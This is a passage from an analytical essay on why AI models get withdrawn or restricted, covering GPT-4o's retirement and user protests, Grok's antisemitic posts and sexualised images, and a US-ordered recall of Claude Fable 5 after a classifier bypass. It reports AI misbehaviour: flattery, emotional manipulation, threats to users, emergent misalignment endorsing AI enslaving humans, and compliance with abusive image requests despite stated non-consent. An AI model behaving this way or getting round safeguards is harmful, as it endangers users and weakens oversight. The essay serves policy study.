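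That share may still be many people. It would be 500,000 of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025. The share probably also understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if the choice had been easy. A petition of 2 February objected that free users could not select the model, and that ChatGPT had for months been moving people to GPT-5, forcing them to switch back by hand. OpenAI's announcement did not give the share among customers who could choose GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in twenty had a subscription that offered the choice, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose.

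Protesters posted more around the February retirement than at any other time in Wu's data, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations with Business, Enterprise or Edu subscriptions could use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, because they use related but separate models.

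The version most protesters had been using did not stay in the API for long, though. OpenAI offered it as chatgpt-4o-latest and removed it on 17 February, a day after the date given in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Developers had about three months' notice. The newest GPT-4o version left in the API dated from November 2024.

| Date | Access to GPT-4o that ended | Access that continued |
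|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | API; custom GPTs for organisations |
| 17 February 2026 | The API's copy of the version used in ChatGPT | API versions of May, August and November 2024; custom GPTs for organisations |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom GPTs for organisations | The three 2024 API versions |
| 23 October 2026 | API version of May 2024 | API versions of August and November 2024 |
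| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | The last two API versions | In some cases, capacity that a developer reserves by arrangement |

OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It allows shorter notice for safety and compliance concerns, the kind of exception O'Brien and colleagues recommended. OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter notice.

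OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers for eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT. It is unlikely to have done so if it thought the model too dangerous for anyone to use, but it might have if it was worried mainly about lonely people in long private conversations. The continued sales are therefore not evidence either way on whether safety played a part in the retirement.

### The lawsuits

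Starting in August 2025, several families sued OpenAI. ITHome reports that seven more lawsuits, filed together in November, alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. One of the best-known cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. His parents sued on 26 August, too late to influence the model's removal or restoration that month.

These are allegations, and filing a lawsuit does not establish that GPT-4o caused anyone's illness or death. OpenAI's admissions are much narrower: that one version flattered users for several days in April 2025, and that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on emotional reliance.

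The lawsuits may well have contributed to the retirement. They were pending when OpenAI announced its decision, and they raised *s*, the share of any harm that the company could expect to pay for. OpenAI mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any safety concern in the announcement, but this is weak evidence either way, because a defendant has good reason not to say that it is withdrawing a product for being dangerous.

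### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected the 1,482 English posts that X's search tool returned for the hashtag #keep4o and the dates 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and two researchers read and classified every post. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, describing it as a friend, a source of comfort or a personality that no other model had. About 13 percent described practical dependence, such as a creative business that relied on the model as a partner. Because 6.3 percent of posts expressed both, roughly a third expressed at least one. More than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

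Lai also examined why individual grievances became a collective protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to invoke users' rights (27.7 percent against 14.9 percent), but not clearly more or less likely to mention grief or friendship. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest words, such as "forced", 52 percent invoked rights. Lai concludes that taking away the choice was a key catalyst for the protest. The counts don't establish this, because a person who writes "forced" is probably already thinking about rights.

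If users had protested in August mainly because they had no choice or warning, they should have protested less when the removal was better prepared. In February they had two weeks' notice but posted more than they had in August. This is only a rough test, because the campaign had six months to grow in between and nobody expected another reprieve to be easy.

Wu followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu defined categories and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into them. About 40 percent of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent cited the model's manner and the quality of its responses, 28 percent cited the lack of an equal replacement, and 11 percent cited personalised help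 or a history of working together. A post could count under two reasons.

Nearly half of the usable posts made a specific demand. Of those, about 42 percent asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, 46 percent asked it to explain or answer for its decisions, and 21 percent objected to changes in the model's behaviour, including safety mechanisms such as switching sensitive conversations to another model. Some posts fell into more than one group, so some of the people who opposed the removal also opposed the milder correction OpenAI had used instead.

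Wu's percentages are provisional. One person independently reclassified 200 posts by the reasons the posters gave, and agreed moderately to well with a majority of five language models. Wu has not yet tested the classification of demands this way.

The strength of attachment may also depend on language or culture. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, more than 90 percent of them from X. Attachment appeared in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito and GPT-5, the model the posters were complaining about, both classified the posts, and Naito alone settled their disagreements. Naito attributes the difference between the two groups to a Japanese tendency to define the self through relationships. The study did not measure that tendency, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as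 age or what they used ChatGPT for.

Naito argues that users' attachment to a model makes later safety changes politically or commercially damaging, so developers should measure attachment early and correct a model before many users become attached. If developers must replace such a model, Naito recommends changing over gradually, with both versions available for a short period. The argument is plausible, but the 150 posts show only how some people felt about losing GPT-4o, not how much their reaction damaged OpenAI.

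None of these studies can show how many GPT-4o users were attached to the model. The researchers sampled people who were already discussing its loss, and anyone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use a protest hashtag. The percentages also count posts rather than people, and some people wrote many of them. Accounts averaged almost ten posts each in Wu's study and nearly four in Lai's. Even Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to about one for every 80,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

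People writing in public may exaggerate their grief to support a campaign. But people who depend on a chatbot because of isolation or shame may never post about it, so the studies could miss some of the most attached users. OpenAI has better evidence in its records of use and cancelled subscriptions, but has published little of it beyond the 0.1 percent figure.

### Why a model's manner can protect it

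OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without difficulty, but customers then persuaded the company to bring it back. People had enjoyed talking to the model, and some had arranged their work or emotional lives around it, so they had a reason to oppose its removal. GPT-4o did nothing to prevent that removal, and its return did not require it to have any aim of its own.

A model's likeable manner can hinder its withdrawal at every stage. Users do not complain about a fault they enjoy, so it is harder to notice, as happened in April. Users who would miss the model make it harder to remove, and they press for its return afterwards. Their attachment would equally protect a model that did resist correction, so it could weaken both safeguards at once.

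It is unclear how much of users' attachment to GPT-4o came from training on their approval. OpenAI had withdrawn the version whose behavior it blamed on that training by the end of April, and the people who mourned GPT-4o in August had mostly been talking to versions that OpenAI considered more balanced. Warmth, familiarity and long habit may have been enough to produce the attachment.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI responded to ordinary customer demand. On this view, the August removal was a product change made without any safety warning, so reversing it sacrificed no safety decision. Coca-Cola did much the same in 1985, when it brought back its original recipe 79 days after replacing it. The explanation fits most of the facts. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, made its future depend on how much they used it, and retired it once few people chose it and newer models had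 taken over some of its popular traits. The volume of protest did not decide the outcome, since the largest wave of posts achieved nothing. OpenAI also did not back down on the September switching, for which it had given a safety reason.

This probably explains why OpenAI acted as it did in August. But a developer that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would face the same demand, and the objections to the September switching suggest that some customers would not accept the reasons. The switching was also a fairly weak test of OpenAI's resolve, because GPT-4o remained available for most conversations. OpenAI has never had to choose publicly between keeping GPT-4o and acting on a warning serious enough to require withdrawing it completely.

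In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that would let anyone run it. OpenAI could not undo the publication, so it would no longer be able to withdraw that version. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action, but those ratings do not cover emotional dependence. Releasing the weights has much less support than continued access. By 11 October 2026 a petition to release them for research had 472 signatures, while one to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930.

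## Grok: restrictions in place of withdrawal

OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to GPT-4o within days of its release, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice kept its chatbot Grok running through a public scandal and restricted only parts of it. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, xAI's social network. Six months later, people used it to make millions of sexualised images, including images of real women and children.

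People can use Grok through its public account on X, where everyone can read its replies, through a private chat window on X, or through xAI's separate app and website. In both scandals, xAI restricted some of these routes and left others open.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the software that passes text to Grok's public account. The change accidentally restored old instructions, according to a company statement quoted by The Post Millennial. These told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, and in that time the account praised Hitler and generalised about people with Jewish surnames, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. xAI deleted posts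 and froze the account on the evening of 8 July, but people could still talk to Grok privately, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. The company published its apology on 12 July as an update on where the account had been, which suggests that the account was out of normal service for about four days.

No government had forced xAI to act. Maginative reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and that the European Commission received a complaint about insults to Polish politicians, but xAI had already frozen the account.

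It was the second such failure in two months. Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May, as US lawmakers noted in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI had blamed an unauthorised modification and promised checks to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. The lawmakers asked what those checks were.

The scandal did not delay xAI's plans. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after freezing the account. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for other AI companies. In September the US government arranged for federal agencies to buy Grok for 42 cents per agency. The Defense Department had probably chosen its suppliers before the posts appeared, so the contract award is weak evidence of what officials thought of the posts,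 but they did not cancel the contract.

Whether xAI had fixed the problem depends on what caused it. In its apology, xAI blamed outdated code and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". If that was right, removing the code would have fixed the problem completely. But on 9 July Musk had written that Grok was too compliant and too eager to please. A few days later he complained that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, and that the problem was in the foundation model, the trained network underneath. On 15 July xAI acknowledged two more faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a joke about it being Hitler, and when they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said.

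### How many sexualised images Grok made

Grok can also produce and edit pictures. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

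To estimate how many were sexualised, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models. One identified the images of women, and the other classified these as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated the share at 41 percent or more, which comes to at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. The definition was also broad, covering anyone in underwear or swimwear.

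An earlier study by the research group AI Forensics examined posts from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. All three studies used AI models to sort the images, so they may share some errors.

The Center's best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is much less certain than its total because it is extrapolated from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the figure a minimum count of child sexual abuse material, but it is an estimate, and the Center's definition of "sexualised" is not a legal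 one. None of the estimates measures how many of the people shown had consented. Even if most of the adults had, which seems very unlikely given the complaints, the number of victims would still be large.

### What users could still do after each limit

X imposed its first limit on 8 January (9 January in Europe), allowing only paying subscribers to create or edit images through Grok's account. TechSpot presumed that subscribers would behave better because X holds their names and card details. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images then fell sharply. But non-subscribers could still use the standalone app, and The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that they could still edit images and digitally undress people. Subscribers could still do this on X itself. SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει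 του DSA* quotes a European Commission spokesman, who objected that child abuse material is not a privilege for paying users.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers, according to DW. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through the account or Grok's chat window in X, but only in countries where such images are illegal, according to The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*.

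Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now ignored most requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's private channels changed much less. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that when a reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to undress him, it did so free of charge in the app, in the chat window on X and on the website, which did not require an account.

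Nine Reuters reporters then tried a series of prompts telling Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that the chatbot still sexualised some of the pictures. It did so even after reporters described the subjects as victims of abuse, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. These tests show that the limits had large gaps, but not how often ordinary users found them, since only a few reporters took part and they were looking for failures.

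Limits on new images also did not remove existing ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL of its image could still open the image.

### Whether X acted before or after the threat of a block

| January 2026 | Governments | X |
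|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tells X to explain itself by 9 January | |
| 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok records; Britain considers a ban on X | Limits image tools on X to subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows the next day | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California opens an investigation | Hours later, announces limits by request and by country |
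| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

X restricted Grok twice, both times after the threat of a ban. Britain was already considering a ban when X introduced the subscriber limit, as TechSpot noted at the time. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Two countries had already blocked Grok when X restricted what subscribers could do.

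The order of events does not prove that governments caused the changes, because victims, journalists and politicians were all complaining at once, and X needed time to build a filter. The limit by country is better evidence, because X continued to offer sexualised images of real people wherever the law allowed them, so it was at least partly concerned with legality. The private routes fit the same explanation. X and xAI had done least to restrict the standalone Grok service, and Ofcom said in February that Britain's Online Safety Act did not let it investigate images made with that service.

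In July 2025 xAI had frozen the account in under a day without any such threat. The difference may be commercial, since posts praising Hitler embarrassed a company that sells advertising, while the image requests brought people to X. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Withdrawing the feature would therefore have reduced X's traffic just when the evidence against the feature was strongest. xAI may also have had few people to push for withdrawal. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

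Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it would have posted about 600,000 during the three-day delay between Ofcom's first contact and the subscriber limit.

### What the blocks and investigations achieved

The national blocks were short. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after receiving assurances about safety measures. Neither country got the image tools removed, and Reuters published its tests two days after Indonesia's block ended. By contrast, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

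The investigations have been slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the British case as still open on 14 October, nine months after it began. Ofcom had issued no provisional finding and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The case's one concrete result was that X fixed a different problem, age checks that had let unverified accounts see pornography.

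The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Officials hoped to make xAI withdraw the chatbot from the EU, according to the newspaper Handelsblatt, as cited in The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders' systems under DSA* (2026). That has not happened, and in December Vergnolle still described the case as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches.

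The scandal did lead the EU to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, part of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that another rule was the best remedy when regulators had yet to enforce the existing ones.

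### When a partial limit is enough

The case for partial limits is that most users had no part in the scandal. Shutting down the whole chatbot would have taken a useful service from people who were using Grok in January to summarise articles, for example, and cutting them off would have protected nobody.

This argument can be made exact with the symbols from the earlier calculation, where *p* is the chance that a warning is right and *H* is the harm if nobody acts. Suppose a limit avoids a share *r*₁ of the harm at cost *L*₁, and full withdrawal avoids a larger share *r*₂ at cost *L*₂. Society should choose withdrawal over the limit only if

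*p* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *H* > *L*₂ − *L*₁.

If the limit stops nearly all the harm, withdrawing the model would prevent little more and would be a waste. So a partial limit is enough when the developer can separate the harmful function from the rest of the model.

xAI could have done this in January. Grok makes its images with a separate generator, Aurora, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes. The company could have switched off all editing of photographs of people, on every route, until its filters worked. Users would have lost some harmless photo editing for a few weeks, and the text chatbot would have been unaffected. Instead, X and xAI set limits according to who was asking, what they asked for and where they lived, and a person determined to undress a classmate could get round all of these. The weakness of X's limits is therefore no argument for withdrawing Grok as a whole.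 It is an argument for withdrawing the image editor.

The same approach fails when the fault lies in the model's general dispositions, because the harm people have noticed may be only one symptom. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the resulting model also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Switching off code-writing would have left the rest of that behaviour in place. Microsoft took this approach in February 2023, after its Bing chatbot had threatened users and declared love for them in long conversations. It capped sessions at five exchanges and kept the service running.

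Grok's behaviour in the Reuters tests may also reflect a general willingness to help with abuse. It sexualised photographs after being told that the people in them had not consented, which suggests that the problem goes beyond missing rules about clothing. The excessive compliance that Musk described would explain both scandals. But the tests covered only images, and poor filters on the image generator could have produced the same result. To tell these explanations apart, xAI would have to check whether Grok is equally willing to help with other kinds of abuse, such as harassing someone in writing.

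The developer usually makes that diagnosis itself, and a narrow fault is much easier to repair than a general one. In July 2025, xAI said that its language model was not to blame, three days after launching Grok 4. The explanation may have been correct, but outsiders could not check it, and a fault in the model would have cast doubt on the new product. A mistaken diagnosis of this kind would be more dangerous with a model that resists correction, because the developer would block the one behaviour it had caught and leave the model running with all its other means of resistance.

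## Claude Fable 5: a recall ordered by the US government

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, about a day after senior officials heard of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the warning minor and had declined to act on it voluntarily. Customers got the model back 19 days later. By contrast, British and European regulators investigated Grok for months without making xAI withdraw its image editor.

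### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help a hacker. Anyone who got past the classifiers could in principle use abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release.

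Anthropic had told officials Fable 5's release date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But the two sides did not trust each other. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had also been widening access to Mythos, at one point to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

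The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found wording that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, which the classifiers should have prevented. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By Axios' count, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

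Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Officials say they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Both accounts may be true, since officials could have pressed for hours without giving Anthropic the details it wanted. They agree that Anthropic had a chance to withdraw the model and did not take it.

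The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't have to publish a letter or hold a hearing before sending it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that this letter had not needed a review by other departments either (S&P Global, 2026).

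Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The order did not bar American citizens from using either model. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic would therefore have had to block foreign users in the United States as well as connections from abroad, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many customers use Claude through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access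 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the restriction would also apply to all of those products. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic could comply that evening only by cutting off every user. Officials had asked it to do so a few hours earlier, although the order itself did not explicitly require it.

The letter's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two authorities behind it. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Nobody had used the second power before to cover all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

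A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive only its answers. The department's export bureau had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the software stays where it is. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply that access may give away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports don't cover the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. The essay therefore finds the government's position a considerable stretch.

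These doubts did not slow the withdrawal. Anthropic faced penalties from the moment the letter arrived, and a court case takes at least weeks. The company obeyed and negotiated, but one of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

### Whether the warning justified a recall

The same evening, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it had exposed as minor and already known. The statement added that other models on the market could find these flaws without any bypass. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. That figure is the number of people who had access to the model, and after three days far fewer may have tried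 it.

In terms of the earlier calculation, Anthropic was arguing that *r*, the share of the harm that a withdrawal avoids, was close to zero, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could use another model. Anthropic's later tests support this. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested on the one demonstrated exploit could reproduce it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

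Outside specialists mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work, since a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it. Moussouris, who once advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on controlling exports of weapons and related technology, called the order "heavy handed", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. SC Media reports that an open letter asking the government to lift the order soon had 126 signatures from the security industry.

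This support is not fully independent. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris and given her the report, and many of the letter's signatories work for companies that had just lost a useful tool. SC Media also quotes Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order but complained that some signatories were now playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

The government was probably less concerned about the flaws in Amazon's report than about the bypasses that might follow. The report persuaded officials that people would soon get past the safeguards to the model's more dangerous abilities, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. If so, it was irrelevant that weaker models could match this particular result, because they could not match the abilities that a thorough bypass of Fable 5 would release. An administration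 official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's answer depends on how its classifiers work. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that a defender or an attacker might make. As a safety margin, they also block a wide range of requests that are probably harmless. A minor bypass gets the model to answer requests in that margin. A more serious one unlocks a single harmful ability, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic, which both designed the margin and decided where it ends, places Amazon's finding within it and says nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by the end of June. By this account, the finding showed little about whether the inner protections would hold, because the design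 allows for some bypasses in the margin.

The government had its own testers, who could have settled the matter. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, does such work. In the exchange that S&P Global describes, he did not say what the evaluation had found. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards might still be too weak for such a model, but this is a surprising finding from the body whose work was supposed to justify the recall.

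Officials may have had another reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not explain how the group might have gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the subject with the company.

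On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not justify 18 days without the model, though nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it approached. A suspension of a day or two while CAISI checked the report would have been easier to defend. Anthropic's refusal is therefore a poor example of institutional reluctance, which means failing to act on a warning that deserved action. Still, nobody outside the company could have known this on the Friday afternoon, because it is hard to tell from a developer's response whether it is right about a warning. Merck, too, had sincerely offered a harmless explanation for the heart attacks linked to its drug, and it was mistaken.

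Anthropic also claimed that the government's standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if any narrow bypass were enough for a recall, because security researchers widely agree that every current model has some. But officials were applying a less strict rule. They said it concerned only models at the level of Mythos or above, and they eventually accepted a fix for one technique. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, held back its new models from the public and released them first to a small group of partners. Such delays could be costly for companies whose every new flagship will reach the same threshold, but this developer expected a wider release within weeks.

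### The terms of return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that let Mythos 5 return to named organisations, citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards. More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5, the less protected model, while the public still had no access to Fable 5, the more protected one. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and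 to help write standards for later models.

The technical repair was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic did not say how many. Moussouris had predicted this trade-off two weeks earlier. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes her view that the fault "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong that Anthropic could not block the technique, but apparently right that trying would weaken the model. If the original finding was as harmless as Anthropic maintained, its customers now get more refusals for very little added safety, and the main benefit of the repair was that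 it satisfied the government.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security. Testers will receive the model with its safeguards so they can try to break those safeguards before general release, and Anthropic will provide staff and computing power to help. This could prevent a repeat of June, when officials learned of a weakness from an investor two days after the launch. But the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, so earlier access alone will not ensure that the two sides agree on what a finding means.

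Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column below applies the scale's four criteria to Amazon's finding, based on public descriptions of it.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even experts, well beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models did the same |
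| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the bypass into an attack takes little effort | Unclear: the wording was simple, but the researchers did further work by hand |
| Discoverability | Anyone can easily obtain the technique | High, once the press had described it |

Even with this scale, officials and Anthropic could have disagreed in June, with one side pointing to the first two rows and the other to the last. Much will depend on how the final version weighs the criteria against each other. In the proposal, Anthropic promises to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" immediately for the worst class of bypass, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple a power grid. But it does not say at what score it would take a model offline, the question it had just fought over with the government.

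### What the order changes for the next developer

The recall of Fable 5 is the clearest case so far of a government making a developer withdraw a widely used model, and the administration that ordered it opposed general regulation of AI. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that made early government access to new models voluntary. At a congressional hearing in July, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he also warned that companies that ignored the voluntary arrangement now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. Officials who dislike rules may even find a recall by private letter attractive, because it binds one company without committing the government to anything in the next case.

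Such a threat can make a company readier to withdraw a model on its own, but only under certain conditions. Let *q* be the chance that the government will order a withdrawal if the developer does nothing, and *L*′ the developer's cost if it does. If the order would avoid the same harm as a voluntary withdrawal, a developer that considers only its own interest acts first when

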